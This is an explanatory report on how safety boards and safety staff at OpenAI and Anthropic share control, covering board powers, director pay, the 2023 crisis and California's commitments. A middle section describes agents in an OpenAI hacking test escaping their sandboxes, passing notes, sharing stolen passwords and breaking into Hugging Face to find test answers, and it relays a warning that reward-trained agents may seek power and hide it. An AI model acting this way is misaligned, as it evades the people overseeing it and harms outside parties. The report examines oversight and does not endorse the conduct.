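# Safety Boards and Safety Staff at AI Developers: Who Holds Control as Teams Grow

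## What is a safety board, and how does it differ from a safety team?

A safety board is a body of mostly part-time members that oversees, or advises on, an AI developer's safety decisions. No statute defines the term, which covers committees of directors, trusts that choose directors, and panels of outside experts. A safety team consists of the developer's full-time employees who test models, build safeguards, write risk reports and prepare release decisions.

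Safety boards and safety teams both exist because the developers think their products could do serious harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) reported that some AI researchers think such systems might escape human control. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to want someone outside its management to be able to stop a release. The safety board formally has that power, but the safety team has nearly all the information the board would need to use it. If the team grows in number and skill while the board stays part-time, does the board keep control, or does it end up approving whatever the staff propose?

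### What each kind of body can legally do

According to a 2023 account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the board of directors in an ordinary company selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else, while stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Directors act by voting together, so a single director cannot order an engineer to stop a test. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form under Delaware law in which directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. That gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not make them answerable to the public if they choose not to.

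A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board has delegated a defined job. It has only the powers the board gave it, and the board can usually take them back. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best-known example. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their safety concerns.

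A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company. It has a mission instead of owners, and state attorneys general can hold its directors to that mission. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit parent. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, the foundation alone appoints the operating company's directors, and it can remove them. If a parent had no other power, it could stop a particular release only by replacing directors or threatening to. This is why it matters that the SSC, a committee of the foundation's board, has its own authority over safety decisions.

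A trust with power to elect directors is similarly removed from the staff who run safety tests. Most trusts hold property for the benefit of particular people, while a purpose trust serves a stated aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust that holds a special class of stock with voting power but no economic value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust, it expected the board, not the trustees, to make the important decisions. The trustees choose directors, who choose the chief executive, whose staff run the tests.

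An advisory panel has no legal power beyond giving its opinion. The company decides what the panel sees and whether to follow its advice, and can disband it. Any influence members have comes from their reputations and their freedom to object or resign in public.

### One release, step by step

Developers differ in the details, but a release runs roughly as follows.

| Step | Who holds the information | Who holds the right to decide |
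|---|---|---|
| Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards | The testers, who have the raw results | Staff and their managers, on what to test and for how long |
| Staff write the risk report | The authors, who know what they left out | Managers, on the text; nobody has yet decided on release |
| Executives propose a release | Executives have the report and can question its authors | Executives, within the company's own policy |
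| The safety board reviews the proposal | The board has the report or a briefing on it; staff have the rest | The safety board, if it has a reserved power; otherwise it can only object |
| The release goes ahead, waits or stops | Staff, who also watch the model once it is in use | Executives, or the full board if a dispute reaches it |

A reserved power is a decision that the company may not take without the safety board's approval. Without one, the board can discuss a decision at the fourth step but not block it.

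The published procedures fit this outline fairly well. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The advisory group is made up of OpenAI leaders, so it is part of the staff, not an outside panel as its name may suggest. Company leadership briefs the SSC on major releases, though OpenAI also promised the committee regular technical reports and contact with the safety and security teams. Much of what the committee learns about a model therefore comes from the people whose proposal it is reviewing.

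At Anthropic the central document is the risk report, which has its own chapter in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, explains that the board and the trust must both approve a risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. They do not have this power over every report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Such a review gives the trustees information beyond the staff's own account, although the reviewer still depends on the company for access.

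The table begins with a model ready for pre-release testing, but many safety decisions don't involve a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain lists decisions that OpenAI employees made along the way, including how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing after a partial fix. A board that reviews releases would not necessarily have learned of these decisions or of the earlier warning signs. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about those signs.

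### Formal authority and real authority

Suppose a village library's rules say that a committee of five residents chooses the books. At first the members read the catalogues and argue over titles. Then the library hires a trained librarian. Ten years later, the librarian draws up a list of 900 titles, which the members first see on the evening of the meeting and approve in ten minutes.

The committee still has all the formal authority, the legal right to decide. The librarian, who knows the books, now has real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Drift of control is the movement of real authority from overseers to staff while formal authority stays where it was. The ten-minute vote is ratification, in which the committee approves a staff proposal without independently judging its merits. Hiring the librarian was a small case of professionalisation, in which salaried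 specialists with their own training, standards and careers replace volunteers or part-timers.

None of this requires bad faith, and the village may well have better books than before. Ratification is also hard to detect from outside, because the minutes would read the same if the members had gone through the list at home, looked into thirty of the titles and found nothing to object to. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence of ratification, and refusals are more informative. *Not For Private Gain* quotes testimony from the *Musk v. Altman* trial in which Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. A committee that only ratified decisions would not have done that, though nobody outside knows which models were involved or what worried the members.

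### Volunteer, part-time, independent

People tend to confuse the terms "volunteer", "part-time" and "independent". A volunteer overseer serves without a salary. A part-time overseer has a main job elsewhere and may or may not be paid for board work. An independent overseer does not work for the management under review. An overseer can be any one of these without being the others, and most members of AI safety boards are part-time and independent but not volunteers.

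OpenAI's tax returns show a shift from unpaid to paid outside directors. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, which collects the nonprofit's filings, shows that Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo received nothing as directors in 2021, 2022 or 2023. Two other outside directors, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, received $75,000 each in 2022. No outside director was paid in 2023, but all of them were in 2024.

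OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024, the annual return that American charities file, lists payments of $140,000 each to three outside directors, $143,702 to Lawrence Summers, and $127,500 each to Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Paul Nakasone and Kolter, who joined partway through the year, received $99,030 and $53,494. Each is listed as working an average of five hours a week. For someone who served the whole year at $140,000, that is about $540 an hour, so it would be misleading to call these directors volunteers.

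The same return counts eight of the nine voting directors as independent, since ordinary board fees do not disqualify a director. The ninth, chief executive Sam Altman, is listed as working five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for its related organisations. All the outside directors' pay came from those related organisations, which include the companies the nonprofit is supposed to control. That pay does not necessarily affect their judgement, but it means "independent" here describes directors' employment more than their financial ties.

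Less is known about pay at Anthropic's trust. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and at least two of the first five had other jobs, as heads of the RAND Corporation and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. But trustees with no stake in the company could still be paid by it, and the announcement gives no figure for their pay. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. On independence, existing trustees pick new ones, but Anthropic says they consult the company when they do.

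Safety boards lack paid, full-time staff of their own who are independent of management. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations.

### Have the safety teams actually grown?

The worry about drift assumes that teams are growing, but there is less evidence of growth than one would expect. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made the broadest recent count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, finding about 373 full-time safety staff at four leading developers, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had around 200 of them and Elon Musk's xAI had two or three, which leaves roughly 170 at the other two developers. Olson calls the count "a rough estimate", and its category of "safety-oriented roles" is loose.

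A different definition of safety staff would give a different number. In August 2024, Fortune reported on departures among OpenAI's "AGI safety" staff, meaning researchers who work on keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. That group excludes an engineer who stops a chatbot from giving harmful medical advice, though that role is also safety-oriented. Outsiders who count from published research miss people who work on safety for part of their week. No developer appears to publish a yearly headcount of its safety team using a fixed definition, and there seem to be no comparable figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Olson's figure of 200 cannot be turned into a growth rate without an earlier figure to compare it with.

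*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published by critics in autumn 2026, says that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The members of those teams may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company, and the total number of safety staff could have risen throughout. OpenAI described an earlier reorganization of its research, safety and policy teams as a way to strengthen collaboration. Still, repeatedly breaking up teams gives staff less chance to build the shared methods and standing that make it hard for a board to contradict them.

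A safety team could also double in size and still shrink as a share of its company if the rest of the company grew faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures cover vacancies, not employees, but they suggest that the commercial side of both companies is growing fastest.

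The balance between board and staff, though, probably depends on how much time each can give to the same questions, not on the safety staff's share of the workforce. The SSC had four named members in September 2024. The tax return lists five hours a week for each, covering all their board duties, so together they had 20 hours, or half of one full-time job. Two hundred safety staff on a 40-hour week put in 8,000 hours, or 400 times as many. That ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different years, but it would still have been 200 to one if OpenAI had cut the team in half.

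## How has oversight at OpenAI changed since 2023?

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, Altman was set to return and three of the four directors were set to leave the board. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to stop a release, and California's attorney general has obtained a written commitment to keep that power in place. Formal oversight is far stronger than it was in 2023, but it is harder to establish how much the overseers know and how they have used their power.

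### The board crisis of November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors whom the tax returns list as unpaid, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They needed nobody else's consent because the nonprofit controlled the company. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed more than $10 billion but had no vote.

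The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to a Verge article reproduced on Techyes. The directors gave no examples at the time. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) described their motive as ostensibly a concern about safety, and reported that the board had apparently learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the company launched its best-known product without the board's involvement or knowledge. The directors depended on the chief executive for information and no longer trusted what he told them.

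Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The employees had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The directors gave way, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. He had no board seat at first and agreed to an investigation.

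The four directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and they did. But they could not make employees stay at a company he didn't run. Employees who could leave, and an investor who could hire them, held the real authority over who led OpenAI.

This episode is weaker evidence about safety teams than it may seem. Nearly the whole workforce signed the letter, and they relied on the threat to quit rather than on knowing more than the directors about dangerous models. The board was also not deciding whether a particular model was safe. The four directors might have kept more of the staff's support if they had laid out their evidence on the first day, so the episode doesn't show whether the board lacked real power or explained itself badly.

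The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 showed how drastic its main power was. Dismissing a chief executive puts every employee's job and shares in doubt, while delaying one model for three weeks does not. A board that can order a short delay therefore has a better chance of getting its way.

### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. An unnamed company representative acknowledged that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety review into a single week, according to Techyes, though a spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. Later that month Sutskever left, as did Jan Leike, his colleague on the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", DailyAI reported.

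On May 28 the board created the SSC. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board but could not make decisions itself. OpenAI already shared a separate deployment safety board with Microsoft. Four directors led the SSC: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five original members were employees: the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. Counting Altman, six of the nine worked for the company.

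The committee's first job was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes within 90 days, which meant that the people who ran those processes would help to judge them. The committee benefited from having the people who knew the most about the models, but it was not independent of management.

After the 90 days, the committee recommended replacing itself with an independent committee. Altman and the five technical heads left the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. Fortune (2024) described the new committee's powers to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches as a step up from making recommendations.

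The committee thus became more independent but lost technical knowledge. Kolter was the only one of its four members who did machine learning research for a living, and the people who could have answered technical questions were no longer members and attended only as guests, if at all.

The committee's first reported work under the new arrangement was a review of o1, which OpenAI had released in preview four days before announcing the change. OpenAI said the members reviewed the test results and the criteria it had used to judge o1 fit for launch, but did not specify whether they did so before the preview came out. The company also promised that the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework with defined criteria for launches. That may matter more than the review of any one model, because part-time members who settle the criteria in advance don't have to win an argument just before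 a launch.

At OpenAI, the heads of the safety teams have changed more often than their overseers. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, by spring 2025 only two of the five technical heads on the original committee, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs. D'Angelo, by contrast, had been a director since before the 2023 crisis. It is usually easiest to imagine control drifting to staff where they outlast their overseers. High turnover among team leaders makes it less likely that they will quietly take over from the board, but it also means the committee keeps losing the people whose judgement it has learned to weigh.

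### What California's attorney general secured

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate in the state and could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, records what OpenAI agreed to in return for his not objecting. Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety committee, told the Associated Press that the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But an outsider could now hold OpenAI to them. The nonprofit's board could previously have taken the powers back by a vote, whereas now it must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to them, and disputes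 go to a court in San Francisco.

Clause 11 gives the SSC authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The power to act on models within the thresholds is valuable because staff run the tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and management could otherwise answer any objection by pointing to a passed test. But the members still need a reason to stop a model that has passed, and most of the material available to them comes from the people who approved it.

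Clause 9 requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security, covering the development and deployment of models. This is potentially stronger than a power to halt, because the company would have to wait for the committee's approval instead of going ahead unless the committee stopped it. A busy or divided committee would therefore delay a model by default. Whether the right works that way in practice depends on which actions the contract covers and what counts as approval. The memorandum leaves both to the contract, adding only that the right should be consistent with OpenAI's existing practice.

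Under Clause 10, the chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. Kolter, the chair, is the only OpenAI official the terms name. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything regularly shared with that board, plus any other material it gets on AI safety. So the company can't brief its directors on a danger and leave Kolter out. But the chair's right covers only what reaches those directors, so if a manager never passes a test result up to them, Kolter won't see it either unless the committee learns of it some other way.

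The remaining safeguard, clause 8, allows the company's directors and the members of the SSC to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, which has directors balance purpose against profit. The clause protects a director who votes to delay a lucrative model from the charge of neglecting shareholders, but it does less to restrain one who wants to release it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A director could sincerely argue that an early release, or the revenue from it, serves that mission, and an outsider would struggle to prove that money was the real reason.

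### What the committee still gets from the company

Clause 13 requires the company to provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the services and resources it reasonably needs, including access to employees, research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. These terms are legally generous to the nonprofit. If the SSC wanted ten engineers to rerun a set of tests, the nonprofit's board could decide that the request was reasonable, and the company would have to supply them.

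Those engineers would still be company employees. Their managers, promotions and shares would all be at the company, and they would expect to return to their old teams. They could do honest work, but would have little to gain from finding a fault that delays a colleague's launch. The committee also has to know what to ask for. The clause doesn't prevent the nonprofit from hiring its own staff, and the nonprofit holds a large stake in a very valuable company, so money need not be the obstacle.

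The overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards also makes oversight less independent. Taylor chairs both, and at the time of the memorandum every SSC member except Kolter sat on both. Clause 14 required that within a year at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. The other directors could remain on both boards and continue to oversee the company they helped direct.

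Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers. The clause is weak evidence that oversight is either strong or weak, though it is slightly odd for a company employee to teach the company's overseers whom they should serve. The training covers legal duties, not the risks of models, and Kolter is exempt because the chair may not join the company's board.

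The attorney general is in a similar position to the committee. According to clause 28, the state relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI told it. Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain large transactions, such as a change of control, but not safety decisions. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. No clause requires the SSC to report to the state or to the public on what it has approved.

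Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal", or could have little connection to what happened inside the company.

### Changes to the safety teams in 2026

In early July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff about plans to leave. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run the safety teams since 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, described an earlier reorganisation in which OpenAI was merging its safety and research work and moving the safety teams under Mia Glaese, newly titled vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

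In a memo defending the change, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct say in how the company shaped models and launches. This is a reasonable aim, because a tester who first sees a model two weeks before launch can't change much about it. But one executive is now responsible for both building models and checking them, and may settle disagreements between the two sides before the SSC hears about them.

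At the end of July, OpenAI changed its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin, for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

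Both sides describe specialists who each cover one kind of danger, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree on whether those specialists still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overall view of the risks, while OpenAI said Jain did. The practical question for the SSC is whom to ask when a model's risks look acceptable separately but worrying together.

There seems to be no public record of whether the SSC approved either change or discussed it beforehand. Reorganising the people who test for catastrophic risk looks like a company action on safety, which would bring it under the approval right in clause 9. But the company may regard it as ordinary management, and may be right under the contract.

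### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, while OpenAI was rearranging its safety teams, some of its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to a test OpenAI was giving them of how well they could hack. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They ran in sandboxes, isolated computers from which they were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. Some of the agents found a way to do both through a server that supplied them with software. They left notes for each other on the server and shared stolen passwords.

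Staff had several chances to stop the Hugging Face incident. Months before, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and they added no new protections. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes this account from the New York Times, which had seen the messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.

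On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The employees on call traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity knocked the server out. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, closed the security holes they knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet by the next day, but OpenAI did not notice until July 19.

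No public account describes the SSC taking part in any of these decisions, and it may have known nothing about them. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other employees had seen it in May and again in June. The information had stopped at least two levels below the board of directors. In the village library, the librarian knew the books and the committee didn't, but nobody at OpenAI with the authority to stop the tests had connected the information. The executives who received the emails, however, had a specific warning and chose speed. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they passed the warning on to the committee.

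The case also showed a limit of the SSC's power to halt releases, which did not apply to the model mainly responsible because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The SSC's approval right does extend to model development, and on a broad reading that includes restarting a hacking test two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. A committee of part-time members could hardly approve every restart, but it could have insisted on being told about this one.

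When OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on July 21, it announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). The company had introduced strict controls that slowed its research, and was regularly briefing the committee on them and their effects. It later promised to take the finished review to the committee and to the staff's Safety Advisory Group. In these accounts, management acts and the committee receives briefings. The members may well have demanded changes in those meetings, but the company has not described any, and the committee seems not to have published a statement about what went wrong.

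OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company limited them to events between July 7 and 13. That period includes the attack but not the decisions of late May, June 27 and July 5, which matter most for oversight. It is not known whether the SSC had a say in the dates.

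To prevent a repeat, OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June 27 run. The company also promised to define which signs of trouble employees must escalate and who may pause a test or approve its restart. Its outline of the new procedure mentions safety, security and research teams but sets no point at which an incident must go to the SSC.

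Official inquiries may reveal more of the record. By early November 2026, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's, were looking into the incident. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warned investigators against focusing on the models' behaviour and neglecting management's decisions. The same caution applies to judging the SSC, because even a detailed account of what the agents did can't show what the directors knew.

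OpenAI released its next major model, Astra, within about two weeks of publishing the technical report. The SSC had the final decision on the release, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that drew on TechCrunch. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of them. The committee presumably allowed the release, but any conditions it set are unknown.

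### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation said that he, like Kolter, would observe the company's board without a vote. If the other members stayed on, the SSC now had at least two people who could read a technical report and notice what was missing.

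Clause 14 requires a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, also seems to supply one. However, the clause refers to a "current" director, which a strict reader could take to mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave as a reason for joining the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, which Christiano put at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, while stressing that the figures were subjective. Christiano argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Capabilities could then rise very fast, because each improvement would produce more and better researchers. Meanwhile, developers train their agents to collect as much reward as possible, which may teach the agents to seek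 power and hide what they have done. Christiano thought the summer's incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if the company "rises to the occasion", and he listed slowing development among the steps a developer might have to take. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, and that outsiders should judge it by results they could verify. A member with these views is unlikely to simply approve the company's decisions, but he can still be outvoted or not be told about the meeting where an important decision is made.

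Christiano remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. In a footnote, the OpenAI Foundation promised that he would withdraw from all matters concerning OpenAI, and from all model evaluations, in that government role. The footnote places no limit on his work for the SSC, but it shows that he does that work part-time, alongside his government job.

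Within a month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, appealed to the SSC and two other bodies. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that they had acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company. The pilot of that scheme later looked more restrictive than the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

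OpenAI rejected their account. It told NPR that it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned its safety commitments (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but the effect on the remaining staff matters to the SSC either way. The committee's best protection against a one-sided briefing is an employee willing to contradict it, and Balesni had been discussing some of this work directly with board members. The committee does not seem to have replied publicly.

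### Staff, meetings and delays

It is unclear whether the SSC has its own employees, and no public document appears to mention any. In November 2025, Calvin's optimism about Kolter's committee depended on whether it was "actually able to hire staff", O'Brien reported. Not For Private Gain later found no public evidence of such hires. The closest arrangement on record to a committee staff dates from the committee's first weeks, when OpenAI committed to consulting outside experts to support the committee's work, including two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. But the company was to retain them, and Joyce was already advising it on security.

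How often the committee meets is also unknown. OpenAI does not seem to have published a schedule, minutes or attendance figures. In July 2026 it said the committee's briefings took place "regularly", which could mean every day or every month.

When the Associated Press asked in 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later gave a partial answer in *Musk v. Altman*, testifying that the SSC had slowed releases, at least through its demands for data. How long the delays lasted is not public.

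Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays" until the company had put certain safeguards in place, although clause 11 allows the committee to require them. The difference matters only if management refuses a request. No refusal has been made public, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee would then order the delay, or whether the company would obey.

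## How has oversight at Anthropic changed since 2023?

Anthropic gave a small trust the power to choose directors and left most decisions about models to its executives, whereas OpenAI gave a small committee the power to stop a model. Since 2023 the trust's share of Anthropic's board has grown from one seat in five to four in seven, and the trust has gained a say over some risk reports. But in the second half of 2026 the company hired one of the trustees as an executive, sold shares to the public, and gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters.

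### How the trust works

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it gave an economic argument for it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but most of the people whom a dangerous AI system might hurt have no contract with its developer. Directors who answer only to stockholders have little reason to protect them. Anthropic therefore made the trust a stockholder with a different aim. Its Class T stock gives it the right to elect certain directors, who have a reason to care what the trustees think if they want to keep their seats.

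The trust acquired this right in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. All three writers are lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, so their account is informed but not neutral. Anthropic said the slow start would let it correct mistakes in what it called an experiment.

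The trust has seats for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and may not have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, who can comment on candidates but not veto them. The chief executive therefore comments on the people who will choose most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. The short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does little work or who annoys the others.

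Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major steps. loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives trustees time to talk to the directors they elected, who would have to be the ones to block a step.

### Who has served

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Global health; heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
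| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development; head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management; interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; heads the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
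| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | June 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics at Harvard; advises the government on national security science | October 2026 | Still serving |
| Fifth seat | Vacant in late October 2026 | | |

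The trust has often been short of members. After Christiano left for a US government job, it had three trustees for more than a year. Only Shah has served throughout, and by late October 2026 two of the four trustees had served for less than five months. Trustees who arrive one at a time and stay for a year or two depend heavily on the company to explain what happened before they joined.

### Safety expertise and governance expertise

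When Christiano left, the trust lost its only specialist in AI alignment, and none of the current trustees has made a career in that field. He later joined OpenAI's safety committee. The change is smaller than it sounds, because four of the first five trustees weren't alignment researchers. Robinson's employer belonged to the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority, so the first trustees probably shared a concern about the risk more than technical knowledge of it.

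The newer trustees suit the trust's main job of picking directors and judging their performance. When Bernanke joined, Shah praised the "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" he had shown in the financial crisis, according to Anthropic. A former central banker also has experience supervising firms that know far more about their own books than any supervisor does. Fontaine's field matters too, because a trustee who knows Washington can tell a serious threat from a bluff. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed limits on the military use of its models.

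But since April 2026 the trustees have had to approve some risk reports and decide when to ask for an outside review. To do this, they need to notice what a report leaves out, for example that testers gave a model too little time or too few tools to show what it could do. Stubbs, who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, can follow a quantitative argument but would have to learn this field's practices. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety closely, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

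That criticism seems right about the membership, but the trust doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of expertise. The trustees could give its empty seat to an alignment researcher.

Trustees also do some work for the company they oversee. Anthropic said Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. He will learn more about the company this way than from briefings, but he will also become a colleague of its staff, and most people find it harder to overrule colleagues.

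### A trustee becomes an executive

The other trustees appointed Cuéllar in January 2026. According to Anthropic, Shah said Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs would be "invaluable" as governments adopted AI. Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 and became an executive at the company.

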